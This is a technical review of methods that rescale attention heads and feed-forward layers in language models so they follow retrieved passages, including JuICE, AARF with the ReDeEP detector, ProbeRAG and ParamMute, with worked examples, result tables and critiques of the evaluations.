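When a head is removed, later components can make up for some of the loss or add to it, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives a method for telling which happened. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct word's lead over its rival. If removing the head reduces the lead by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. If the lead falls by more than 0.5, later components are contributing less to it than before, which the paper calls downstream breakage. Li and colleagues didn't separate direct from indirect effects, so either response could have affected the drop from 0.24 to 0.14.

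Interventions can also strengthen each other. Ahmad and colleagues found two neurons behind a model's true-or-false verdicts. Weakening both affected later components more than weakening either one did, and at low strengths the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. They attribute this to the other neuron still supplying part of the signal when only one is weakened.

These knock-on effects may be fairly local among attention layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, removing one attention layer barely changed the contributions of most later attention layers, apart from the one that compensated. However, the removal weakened the contributions of many later feed-forward layers.

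### How JuICE chooses heads and why it runs twice

JuICE deals with role changes when it selects heads and with interference when it answers a prompt. Li and colleagues run the first three steps below once per model and the last two for every prompt.

1. Take four examples, covering several kinds of conflict.
2. Scale one head at a time, up and down, by several factors. Add up the resulting changes in the probability of the first token of the wanted answer, with a separate total for each kind of conflict.
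3. Discard every head with a negative total for any kind of conflict, and rank the rest by their combined totals. Keep the best heads for amplifying and the best heads for weakening: five of each in smaller models and ten of each in larger ones.
4. Run the model on the prompt without changing anything, and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
5. Run the model on the same prompt again, and add a scaled copy of each saved output to the output of the same head.

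With o₁ for a head's output in the first run, o₂ for its output in the second run before the addition, and β for the scaling factor, the head's new output is:

o = o₂ + β · o₁

Li and colleagues used validation data to set one factor between 0 and 5 for heads to amplify and another between 0 and −3 for heads to weaken. The method needs very few examples. With Gemma, results stayed strong when they varied the number of examples from one to ten.

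For comparison, they also tested a single-run version called JuNE (Just Run Once), which scales the outputs of the same heads as they are computed. Its formula is o = (1 + β) · o₂, which is ordinary suppression with λ = 1 + β. At β = −1, a single run sets the head's output to zero, whereas two runs leave o₂ − o₁, the change in the head's output caused by the interventions on earlier heads.

That remainder can be useful. Suppose a head copies "Rome" in the first run, but recalls "Paris" once an earlier head has lost its influence. Subtracting the saved output pushes against "Rome" and keeps the new support for "Paris", which zeroing the head would discard. JuICE can therefore do more than suppress a component. It is close to steering, because it adds a vector that comes from the model's own first run on the same prompt.

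### A two-layer model that copies and recalls

Li and colleagues analysed this case mathematically in a transformer with two layers, one attention head in each and no feed-forward layers. The model learns two tasks. In the recall task, the prompt contains a subject such as "France" among irrelevant words and ends in a query token q. The right answer is the fact linked to the subject, here "Paris". In the copying task, q appears both earlier in the prompt and at the end, and the right answer is the word that followed it the first time.

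The recall and copying tasks involve no conflict individually, but they conflict when one prompt fits both. For the prompt "… France … q Rome … q", the answer is "Paris" under the recall task and "Rome" under the copying task.

The first head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Rome" is marked as following q. From the final q, the second head attends with strength C₁ to tokens that follow an earlier q, and with strength C₂ to subjects. When it attends to an ordinary word, its output weights raise the score of that same word, with strength C₃. When it attends to a subject, they raise the score of the subject's memorised answer, with strength C₄. The second head therefore stores both a copying rule and memorised facts.

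For a prompt of T tokens, the softmax in the second head divides its attention among "Rome", "France" and the T − 2 other tokens, each of which gets a weight of about 1 before normalisation. The scores of the two answers are approximately:

Score of "Rome" = C₃ · e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂ + T − 2)

Score of "Paris" = C₄ · e^C₂ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂ + T − 2)

The denominators are equal, so the model gives the memorised answer when e^C₁ · C₃ < e^C₂ · C₄ and copies from the prompt otherwise. The attention strengths appear as exponents, so a small change in where the head attends can outweigh a large difference in how strongly it writes.

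Removing the first head removes the marks, so the second head can no longer find the word that followed q, and "Rome" becomes one more irrelevant token with a weight of about 1. The second head still responds to "France", so it now mainly recalls "Paris" instead of copying "Rome" as it did in the intact model, even though its parameters are unchanged.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of each intervention. Let e^C₁ = 40, e^C₂ = 10, C₃ = C₄ = 6 and T = 12. In the intact model, "Rome" scores 6 × 40/60 = 4 and "Paris" scores 6 × 10/60 = 1. With the first head removed, the denominator is 10 + 11 = 21, so "Rome" scores 6 × 1/21 and "Paris" scores 6 × 10/21.

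| Intervention, with the aim of recalling "Paris" | Score of "Paris" | Score of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Remove the first head | 2.86 | 0.29 |
| Remove both heads in a single run | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Run twice and subtract both saved outputs | 1.86 | −3.71 |

Both heads help the model copy, so Li and colleagues assume that a single-run method would remove both. That would leave nothing to recall the fact, and the model would pick at random from its whole vocabulary. The two-run method keeps the second head's new contribution (2.86 and 0.29) and subtracts its saved one (1.00 and 4.00), so the model answers "Paris".

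Removing the first head alone also produces "Paris", so the example doesn't prove that a second run is necessary. A single run fails here if it removes every head with a bad score. A single-run method that rescored the second head after removing the first could detect that the second head had become useful.

Li and colleagues also show that training can produce such a head. Two steps of gradient descent on the two tasks, starting from zero weights, are enough if the first layer already works perfectly, attention is linear and all token vectors are exactly orthogonal. No training example contains a conflict, so a model can learn conflicting rules from consistent data. The balance between C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₄ depends partly on how many examples of each task the model has seen. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that models give memorised capitals more often for countries that are common in their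 training data.

The model in the theory has no feed-forward layers and only one head in its second layer, so that head almost has to hold both the copying rule and the fact table. A large model has hundreds of heads that could divide these jobs. The theory therefore shows that one head can both recall facts and copy from the passage, but only measurements like the one on Gemma can show whether heads in real models do.

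### Results when the model should follow the passage

Li and colleagues tested passage-following on five datasets. NQ-Swap pairs questions with passages in which another name replaces the correct answer. The other four datasets come from MemoTrap, where an instruction conflicts with a familiar text. One prompt asks for a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early", so the memorised ending "never" is wrong. The researchers used examples of this proverb-ending task to select the heads for all five datasets.

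The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the one the prompt called for. PH3 used 200 examples to select heads, as in its original version.

| Model and dataset | No intervention | Prompt | Contrastive decoding | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NQ-Swap | 38.7 | 40.9 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Gemma, hate speech ending | 70.7 | 73.2 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Gemma, history of science | 29.9 | 38.0 | 16.9 | 46.5 | 47.0 |
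| Gemma, proverb ending | 26.5 | 26.6 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 74.6 |
| Gemma, proverb translation | 59.0 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemma, average | 45.0 | 47.4 | 51.1 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA2, NQ-Swap | 24.5 | 39.6 | 29.8 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA2, hate speech ending | 57.3 | 58.5 | 65.4 | 63.4 | 93.9 |
| LLaMA2, history of science | 13.3 | 21.3 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 50.2 |
| LLaMA2, proverb ending | 26.6 | 25.7 | 28.6 | 68.7 | 77.1 |
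| LLaMA2, proverb translation | 52.8 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| LLaMA2, average | 34.9 | 39.5 | 39.6 | 51.9 | 66.6 |
| LLaMA3, NQ-Swap | 18.5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| LLaMA3, hate speech ending | 51.2 | 53.7 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 78.4 |
| LLaMA3, history of science | 72.9 | 71.7 | 73.1 | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| LLaMA3, proverb ending | 24.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 48.5 | 75.4 |
| LLaMA3, proverb translation | 50.1 | 51.8 | 54.1 | 63.6 | 70.7 |
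| LLaMA3, average | 43.4 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 55.6 | 66.8 |

(The paper prints an average of 41.4 for contrastive decoding with LLaMA2, but its five scores average 39.6.)

JuICE has the best average for every model, including three that are not in the table. It also uses only four examples. When PH3 used only those four, its averages fell to 55.8 for Gemma, 37.1 for LLaMA2 and 45.1 for LLaMA3.

NQ-Swap is the only dataset of the five that resembles answering from retrieved text, and JuICE does much worse there. With LLaMA3 it gives the passage's answer to only 35.3% of the questions, barely more than contrastive decoding at 34.7%. JuICE leads contrastive decoding by 1.5 points in Gemma and by a wide margin in LLaMA2, where it leads PH3 by only 1.3 points. Contrastive decoding is clearly better in the other three models, by 41.0 to 27.4 in OLMo, 41.1 to 30.1 in Phi-2 and 37.0 to 13.0 in StableLM.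 Over all six models, contrastive decoding averages about 40% on NQ-Swap and JuICE about 36%.

Much of JuICE's overall gain comes from completing proverbs. With LLaMA3, it scores 75.4 on that task and contrastive decoding scores 33.1, which accounts for more than half of the difference between their averages. JuICE and PH3 also had the advantage of choosing heads using examples from this task, while contrastive decoding uses no examples. Without the proverb task, JuICE still has the best average with LLaMA3, at 64.7 against 57.4 for PH3 and 55.7 for contrastive decoding. The method therefore helps on other tasks too, but by less than its overall average suggests.

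Contrastive decoding has also improved since. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) presents a method that beat the standard version by 6.7% to 11.6%, depending on the model, on NQ-Swap and another dataset full of conflicts. On general question-answering datasets with few conflicts, standard contrastive decoding was on average 8.1% less accurate than ordinary decoding. All five datasets in the JuICE tests consist of conflicts, so the tests don't show whether JuICE also lowers accuracy when the passage and the model's memory agree.

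### What the second run adds and costs

The single-run version of JuICE averages 52.4 for Gemma, 48.6 for LLaMA2 and 53.4 for LLaMA3 on the five passage-following datasets. The second run adds 13 to 18 points in these models, 8.3 in StableLM, 1.9 in OLMo and 0.9 in Phi-2. The benefit again varies by task. In Gemma, the second run raises the score for proverb endings from 26.8 to 74.6 and the score for NQ-Swap from 38.7 to 58.4, but a single run does slightly better on the history of science and on translating proverbs.

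JuICE can also make models favour memory. Without an intervention, all three models give the correct memorised answer less than 1% of the time under coherent conflicts, across the six kinds of fact. A single run raises this share to 52.7% in Gemma, 71.1% in LLaMA2 and 73.7% in LLaMA3, and two runs raise it to 73.4%, 83.0% and 84.7%. A single run therefore achieves most of the gain, by scaling heads that help in every version of the prompt. Accuracy on clean prompts stays about the same or improves.

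The wording of the prompt still affects JuICE's results. When Li and colleagues rephrased the prompts without choosing new heads, JuICE's share of memorised answers under substitution conflicts fell by 7 to 13 points in these models, to between 65% and 76%. The unmodified models gave memorised answers to only 2% to 3% of the same rephrased prompts.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that saving outputs takes extra memory and may slow the model slightly, and that JuICE may not suit applications where efficiency matters most, but they report no timings. Running the model twice on the full prompt takes roughly twice the computation, which is a serious drawback when retrieved passages are long. PH3 needs only one run. Contrastive decoding also needs two, but one of them leaves out the passage, which is usually the longest part of the prompt. Because JuICE's second run needs only what the first has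 already produced at the same layer, the two runs could in principle go through the layers side by side, which would save time but not computation.

### Shared heads in conflicts between two memorised facts

Pham and colleagues also tried JuICE on their models that had memorised contradictory answers. The models were GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, and the contradictory texts covered both real subjects and invented people. Their version of JuICE only amplifies, adding five times the saved outputs of the 30 heads that contribute most to the wanted answer. For comparison, they zeroed the 30 heads that contribute most to the unwanted answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model switched to the wanted answer.

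| Model | Invented people: JuICE | Invented people: zeroing | Real subjects: JuICE | Real subjects: zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.0% | 64.6% | 77.7% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.5% | 43.2% | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| OPT-2.7B | 99.4% | 47.6% | 68.4% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.9% | 42.5% | 48.3% | 33.1% |

JuICE works better than zeroing in every case, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second run, because one method strengthens the wanted answer and the other weakens the competing one. JuICE is less effective on real subjects in all four models, while zeroing is less effective in two and slightly more effective in the other two.

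The same experiments give independent evidence that heads support more than one answer. Pham and colleagues took the 30 strongest heads for each answer and excluded those that also contributed strongly to the competing answer. Depending on the model, this left an average of 7 to 14 heads for invented people and 5 to 11 for real subjects. More than half of the strongest heads therefore supported both answers, at least as measured by projecting each head's output onto the vocabulary.

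Dropping the shared heads from JuICE either helped or made no difference. On real subjects, its success rate rose to 73.2% in Llama-3.2-1B, 87.1% in OPT-2.7B and 55.5% in Qwen3-4B, and stayed the same in GPT-2 XL. When zeroing heads on data about invented people, leaving the shared heads in place raised the success rate by 2 points in GPT-2 XL and by 39 to 52 points in the other models, as one would expect if zeroing a shared head also removes support for the wanted answer. On real subjects, leaving them in place lowered the success rate of zeroing in all four models, by up to 13 points.

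Pham and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, where real names appear in many uncontrolled contexts, so fewer heads specialise in one answer. If the same is true when a memorised answer conflicts with a passage, suppressing only specialised heads will be harder for real facts than tests on invented facts suggest.

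## Turning feed-forward layers down when an answer looks unsupported

PH3 and JuICE alter the network for every prompt, including those where the model would have followed the passage anyway. If outright conflicts are rare in real retrieval, most of these alterations carry a risk and bring no benefit. An alternative is to monitor the model as it answers and intervene only when the answer seems to depart from the passage. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *ReDeEP*, built a detector for this purpose, also called ReDeEP, and a method called AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN) that acts on its warnings. (They are not the team behind *Task Matters*.)

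The detector looks for RAG hallucinations, which are statements that an accurate and relevant passage contradicts or fails to support. A knowledge conflict can cause a hallucination but doesn't always. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 70B has memorised that a Chinese lunar mission brought back 1,731 grams of samples, but it correctly repeats the passage's figure of 1,935.3 grams for a later mission.

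### The two scores behind ReDeEP

The external context score estimates how far the output draws on the passage through a given attention head. For each token the model writes, ReDeEP finds the 10% of passage tokens to which the head attends most and averages their final-layer vectors into one vector, e. It then compares e with the final-layer vector x of the current token:

E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

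The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is high when the head attends to text that resembles what the model is writing. A low score means either that the head attended to the wrong text or that later processing lost the information the head had retrieved.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the predicted distribution. ReDeEP multiplies the residual stream by the vocabulary matrix just before and just after the layer, which gives two sets of word probabilities, p and q. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, where m is the average of p and q:

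P = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Suppose a layer raises "Paris" from 30% to 60% and lowers "Rome" from 70% to 40%. With natural logarithms, its score P is about 0.046. A layer that makes the reverse change also scores 0.046, because the formula is symmetric. P therefore measures how much a layer changed the prediction, but not whether it pushed towards the memorised answer. *FACTUM* (2026) adds that reading the residual stream through the vocabulary matrix is unreliable.

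Sun and colleagues computed both scores for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average context score was higher for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. In the later feed-forward layers, the parametric score was higher for hallucinated responses.

The detector uses a set A of heads and a set F of feed-forward layers whose scores track hallucinations closely. The paper calls them copying heads and knowledge FFNs. The first name rests on a moderate correlation (0.41 to 0.46) between how strongly a head's weights favour copying and how closely its score is related to hallucination. The hallucination score for a token is:

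H = α · Σ P (over the layers in F) − β · Σ E (over the heads in A)

The weights α and β are positive. The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens. A second version of ReDeEP works on chunks of text. For each chunk of the response, it finds the passage chunk that receives the most attention, and a separate embedding model measures how similar the two are. This version averages the parametric score over the tokens of each response chunk.

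### How well ReDeEP detects hallucinations

The main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5. The second dataset, Dolly, covers summaries, question answering and information extraction, all with accurate passages.

| Model and dataset | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks | Best competing method |
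|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 |

The chunk version clearly leads on Dolly, but AARF uses the token version, which has only a small lead, if any. On RAGTruth, most of the token version's accuracy comes from the context score. With that score alone, the AUC was 0.723 in Llama 2 7B, 0.804 in Llama 2 13B and 0.734 in Llama 3 8B. Adding the feed-forward score raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. On Dolly, the two scores were about equally informative.

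Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, retested ReDeEP separately on each of RAGTruth's three tasks, again using AUC.

| Model | Describing a business from structured data | Answering questions | Summarising news | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
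| Llama 2 13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

The combined figure is higher than that for any single task because the tasks differ in how often models hallucinate. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of business descriptions, 52% of answers and 46% of summaries. A detector can therefore score well just by recognising the business descriptions, which come with distinctive structured data. Dubanowska and colleagues built a classifier that flags every business description and nothing else, and its AUC was 0.712, almost as high as ReDeEP's.

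ReDeEP's detector also depends on settings that don't transfer between datasets. With settings tuned on RAGTruth, its AUC on Dolly fell to 0.50, or chance, in Llama 3 8B. For that model, the token version uses 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers on RAGTruth but only one on Dolly, so "knowledge FFN" can't refer to a fixed part of the network. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations did slightly better than ReDeEP within RAGTruth but also fell to about chance on another dataset.

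Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object in *LUMINA* that although the two scores correlate with hallucination, nobody had shown that they measure how much a model uses the passage or its memory. Their context measure replaces the retrieved documents with random ones and records how much the predicted next word changes, which is closer to a direct test of whether the model depends on the documents. On HalluRAG, another question-answering dataset, their detector reached an AUC of at least 0.915 in all three models tested, against 0.677 to 0.787 for ReDeEP. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty also beat ReDeEP in all three.

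### How AARF changes the network

AARF computes the hallucination score for each token during generation. If the score is at or below a threshold τ, the model runs as usual. If it is higher, AARF multiplies the output of the heads in A by a factor greater than 1 and the output of the feed-forward layers in F by a suppression coefficient λ between 0 and 1. AARF doesn't change the model's weights.

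Sun and colleagues chose the values by grid search. On RAGTruth, they multiplied the heads by 5 and the feed-forward layers by 0.2, with τ at 0.4 for the Llama 2 models and 0 for Llama 3 8B. On Dolly, they used milder factors of 2 and 0.5, with τ at 0.6. AARF's formulas imply that it uses the same layers as the detector. If so, on RAGTruth it turns 30 of Llama 3 8B's 32 feed-forward layers down to a fifth of their strength.

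In the invented France example from the first section, a memory head adds 2.0 to "Paris", a feed-forward layer adds 1.5 to "Paris" and a context head adds 3.0 to "Rome". The table shows how each half of AARF, scaling the context head and scaling the feed-forward layer, affects the lead of "Rome" over "Paris", ignoring any effects on later layers.

| Intervention | Lead of "Rome", RAGTruth factors | Lead of "Rome", Dolly factors |
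|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Weaken the feed-forward layer only | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Strengthen the context head only | 11.50 | 2.50 |
| Both | 12.70 | 3.25 |

Either half alone would change the answer, but strengthening the head has by far the larger effect. In a real network, their relative effects depend on how much each component contributes, so only testing each half separately can show which one matters.

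### What AARF achieved

To test AARF, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the passage and two answers, one from the model with AARF and one from the unmodified model. They told GPT-4o to choose the more truthful answer, allowing ties but discouraging them.

| Model | RAGTruth: AARF better / tie / worse | Dolly: AARF better / tie / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 155 / 185 / 110 | 28 / 54 / 18 |
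| Llama 2 13B | 160 / 178 / 112 | 30 / 57 / 13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 170 / 183 / 97 | 19 / 66 / 15 |

The RAGTruth leads are too large to be chance, but on Dolly only the lead for Llama 2 13B is. AARF's answer was judged worse in 22% to 25% of the RAGTruth comparisons, which is a high rate for a method that is supposed to leave good answers alone. The results don't include a hallucination rate, so they don't show how many hallucinations AARF removed. They also don't include context recall or memory recall, so AARF's better answers may not come from suppressing memorised ones.

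GPT-4o, the judge, isn't very reliable either. In one of the paper's examples, the model is given three numbered passages and asked how to boil potatoes so they peel easily. With AARF, it recommends a drill and a toilet brush and credits passage 3, but the trick comes from passage 1. The unmodified model describes passage 3 correctly. GPT-4o preferred the AARF answer, and the paper presents the case as an improvement in attribution.

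### ProbeRAG marks the conflict and redirects attention

ProbeRAG also detects before it intervenes, but it checks the passage before the model starts to answer. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2026), first released in October 2025 under a title beginning "Probing Latent Knowledge Conflict", describes three steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the passage into single-sentence facts, and an embedding model picks the ten most relevant to the question.
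2. The language model reads each fact, and a small classifier, called a probe, decides from its hidden state whether the fact conflicts with what the model has memorised. Tags mark the conflicting facts in the prompt.
3. A version of the model trained to attend to tagged facts writes the answer.

The researchers trained the probe on 1,000 examples from MQuAKE, a dataset that pairs true facts with altered ones. It classified 97% to 98% of MQuAKE test facts correctly across three models, and 80% to 89% of the facts in three question-answering datasets. They describe the agreeing and conflicting states as linearly separable, meaning a flat boundary could divide them, but neither the two-dimensional plot nor the three-layer non-linear probe they offer as evidence establishes this. The probe also receives each fact on its own, so it may be detecting statements that the model represents as false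 or unfamiliar rather than a conflict between two answers.

Training for the third step combines the usual language-modelling loss with a penalty for ignoring tagged text:

L = (1 − w) · L_text + w · average(1 − a)

Here a is the attention from a token to an earlier tagged token, and the average covers all such pairs. The researchers set the weight w to 0.1. Each token's attention adds up to a fixed total, so a larger w leaves less for the question and the rest of the passage. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 55% at w = 0 to 64% at w = 0.1, but dropped to 20% at w = 0.7.

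ProbeRAG strengthens the passage's influence without muting any memory component. The researchers argue that guiding the model is better than changing it, because altering memorised knowledge risks making the model forget it. The distinction isn't clear-cut, because their method fine-tunes the model on 13,500 examples, most of which contradict what it knows.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the answer the passage supports. ConFiQA, limited here to single-hop questions, is the dataset used for fine-tuning. FaithEval passages use plausible reasoning to reach an unusual conclusion, and the SQuAD passages contain altered facts.

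| Version | ConFiQA | FaithEval | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model with the passage | 49.0 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| Full ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 64.4 | 53.3 |
| Without splitting and filtering the passage | 87.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 |
| Without the probe | 86.4 | 47.6 | 44.1 |
| Without the attention penalty | 86.4 | 50.9 | 40.2 |

On ConFiQA, the version without the probe achieves most of the gain, probably through ordinary fine-tuning on similar questions. The probe matters more on the other two datasets, where the version without it does worse than the unmodified model. In a separate test, adding tags to an unmodified model's prompt, without any training, raised exact matches from 38.1% to 55.4%.

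Another test varied the probe's quality and measured F1, the word overlap with the correct answer. Without a probe, F1 was 61.7. A random probe lowered it to 60.3, one that was right 56.4% of the time raised it to 65.7, and the standard probe, which was right 86.7% of the time, raised it to 74.4. Accurate tags are therefore better than random ones, but no version tagged every fact, so the test doesn't show that selecting facts is better than tagging them all.

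### What detection errors cost

Even a mediocre detector can make the intervention worthwhile, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unfaithful, and the intervention repairs half of the unfaithful answers it is applied to but spoils 5% of the faithful ones. Applied to every answer, it makes 25 repairs and causes about 48 new errors. If it is applied only to answers flagged by a detector that catches 80% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 20% of the faithful ones, it makes 20 repairs and causes about 10 errors. But a detector that flagged half of all answers at random would halve both the repairs and the errors of the first case, leaving more harm than good. ReDeEP's detection is near chance on unfamiliar data, so it could have the same problem there.

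A missed detection leaves the model's answer unchanged, but a false detection can turn a good answer into a bad one. This is a particular risk for AARF when the passage is irrelevant and the model correctly answers from memory, because such an answer would probably have a low context score. Models already follow irrelevant passages too often. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study in which six models dropped their trained answer in over 60% of cases when given context, whether or not it was relevant.

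Even a correct detection does harm if the passage is wrong. ProbeRAG's probe detects that a fact conflicts with the model's memory, but not which of the two is right, and the next step always favours the passage. In one FaithEval question, engineers test how well building designs withstand earthquakes, and the passage gives faster construction as the main benefit of such testing. ProbeRAG tags that claim and answers that buildings will be built faster, which the benchmark counts as correct.

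Neither paper measures the damage from false detections separately. The ProbeRAG benchmarks consist largely of conflicts, so false detections have few chances to do harm. The AARF comparisons include any such damage, but they have no version that intervenes on every token, so they can't show whether intervening only after a detection helped.

Better detectors may be available. *RAGognizer* (2026) trains a detector into the language model and reports an AUC of 0.938 when the passage contradicts memory, but only 0.693 with no passage. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) compared ways of deciding when to intervene, using a vision-language model. Detectors that used the model's internal states reached F1 scores of at most 25 out of 100 on unfaithful cases, while Claude 3.7, a stronger outside model, reached 98. An outside check this accurate takes extra computation, and a system that has one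 could ask for a new answer instead of adjusting the network.

A signal that detects a problem inside a model also may not be able to fix it. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found signals of hallucination in medical language models, but steering along them didn't reduce hallucination. AARF and ProbeRAG partly avoid this difficulty because they use the signal to decide when or where to act, then change something other than that signal.

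### Separating weaker feed-forward layers from stronger attention

AARF always applies its two changes together, and the paper's ablation study covers only the detector, so the improvement could come entirely from strengthening the attention heads. ProbeRAG doesn't show whether weakening feed-forward layers helps, because it never weakens one. *COMPASS* (2025) describes another method triggered by a detector, but that method rescales only attention heads.

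Two further results from Sun and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from strengthening attention heads. When Llama 2 7B hallucinated, GPT-4o judged that the heads had attended to text containing information needed for a truthful answer in 65.2% of cases. That information was then lost before it reached the output, a fault that stronger heads might correct directly. The context score was also the more useful of the detector's two scores on RAGTruth, though a component that helps detect hallucinations isn't necessarily a good place to intervene.

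They also tested feed-forward layers separately, but increased their output, whereas AARF reduces it. Multiplying the output of five knowledge FFNs by ten made truthful answers much less likely than doing the same to neighbouring layers. This shows that an extreme increase is harmful, but not that a reduction helps.

Removing the feed-forward block from a single layer is closer to suppression. The researchers measured how strongly Llama 2 7B favoured its memorised answers on three question-answering datasets, with and without that block.

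| Dataset | Intact model | Without layer 32 (the last) | Without layer 16 | Without layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1.44% | 0.52% | −1.61% | 1.33% |
| SQuAD | 5.10% | 1.24% | 2.18% | 3.30% |
| Natural Questions | 4.45% | 2.55% | 2.16% | could not be computed |

Removing either of the later layers reduced the lean towards memory on every dataset, with the attention heads unchanged. This is the best evidence in the paper that feed-forward suppression has an effect of its own. But the lean was small to begin with, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for the models with a layer removed, so some of the reduction may have come from the models getting worse at answering overall.

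## Muting eight feed-forward layers in Llama 3 8B

ParamMute tests feed-forward suppression more directly than AARF because it leaves the attention heads at their normal strength. Huang and colleagues switch off the feed-forward block in eight of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct for every prompt, and train the model to answer from retrieved passages while those blocks are off. This training makes the results harder to interpret, because fine-tuning alone can teach a model to follow retrieved passages.

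The first version of the method, OpenBMB's *PIP-KAG*, deleted the chosen blocks, removing 13% of the model's parameters. Each feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B holds about 176 million of the model's 8.03 billion parameters, so 13% corresponds to six blocks. ParamMute mutes eight blocks, which hold about 17.5% of the parameters. It keeps them in the model, but its main setting is a suppression coefficient (λ) of 0, which has the same effect on the answer as deleting them.

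Because the blocks are kept, users can turn them back up. In the instructions published with their code, Huang and colleagues suggest adjusting λ to control how much the model relies on memory, with values above 1 for more reliance. Their sample code sets λ to 0.25.

### A benchmark made from the model's own mistakes

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark called CoFaithfulQA (CoConflictQA in the code) to test cases in which the passage is accurate and the model's memory is wrong. Many conflict tests instead plant a false statement in the prompt. They took questions and passages from existing datasets, including HotpotQA, Natural Questions and NewsQA, recorded what Llama 3 8B Instruct answered without the passage, and kept the questions on which that answer conflicted with the passage.

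A faithful answer to these questions is also correct, which makes the benchmark closer to the purpose of retrieval than a test that rewards "Rome" as the capital of France. The benchmark is also specific to Llama 3 8B. Another model may correctly answer from memory many of the questions that Llama 3 8B gets wrong, so its memory would agree with the passage. The benchmark's size is partly unclear because the paper lists 572 unfaithful cases for Natural Questions in one table and 1,409 in another.

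Like ProbeRAG, ParamMute can't distinguish accurate passages from false ones. The sample prompt included with the code is a fake news article in which Joe Biden becomes the 45th president in 2017. The unmodified model rejects the claim and names Donald Trump, while ParamMute answers "Joe Biden".

### Choosing layers by how many neurons are active

Huang and colleagues treat each key-value pair in a feed-forward layer as a neuron. They use the share of active neurons, those with a positive coefficient, as a proxy for how much the model draws on memory. For an input x and a layer l with d neurons, the activation ratio is:

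R_l(x) = (number of neurons with aᵢ > 0) / d, where a = f(x · Kᵀ)

They average this ratio over unfaithful cases and over faithful cases, and subtract:

ΔR_l = average R_l (unfaithful) − average R_l (faithful)

Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons. If an average of 5,000 were active in unfaithful cases and 4,700 in faithful ones (invented numbers), the ratios would be 34.9% and 32.8%, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The method ranks the layers by this gap and mutes the top N. With N = 8, it selects layers 19 to 26.

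Huang and colleagues call these eight layers "unfaithfulness-associated FFNs" and place them at 70% to 90% of the model's depth. But layers 19 to 26 of 32 start at about 60% and end at 81% if the numbering starts at one, or 84% if it starts at zero.

The measure counts neurons without regard to what they do. A layer can have more active neurons because it is recalling a fact, because the text is harder to process, or because many neurons are only barely active. The ratio alone can't distinguish between these causes.

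### What the unfaithful label means

Huang and colleagues measured the activations with the passage in the prompt. The diagram on their NeurIPS poster shows the passage and the question as the input, and the measurement script takes a prompt that includes the passage.

The labels are more of a problem because the script's listed inputs don't include the model's answer after reading the passage. The script takes the prompt, the model's closed-book answer and a flag for whether that answer is right. A case therefore counts as unfaithful if the closed-book answer conflicts with the passage, even if the model would have followed the passage when given it.

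This mismatch probably affects most of the unfaithful cases. On CoFaithfulQA, a set of questions with conflicting closed-book answers, the unmodified model gave the passage's answer about 63% of the time and the memorised one about 11%. The gap in activation is therefore between questions on which the model recalls the wrong answer and questions on which it recalls the right one. These groups could also differ in many other ways, such as how obscure the subject is or how surprising the passage is to the model. Even if the script has the model read its closed-book answer after the passage, that answer is wrong in one group and right in the other.

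A cleaner comparison would use only questions the model gets wrong closed-book, and split them by whether it repeats its wrong answer or follows the passage when given one. A difference between right and wrong recall could not then explain any gap between the groups. Without such a comparison, the evidence that the chosen layers cause unfaithful answers has to come from changing those layers.

### What counts as active in a gated layer

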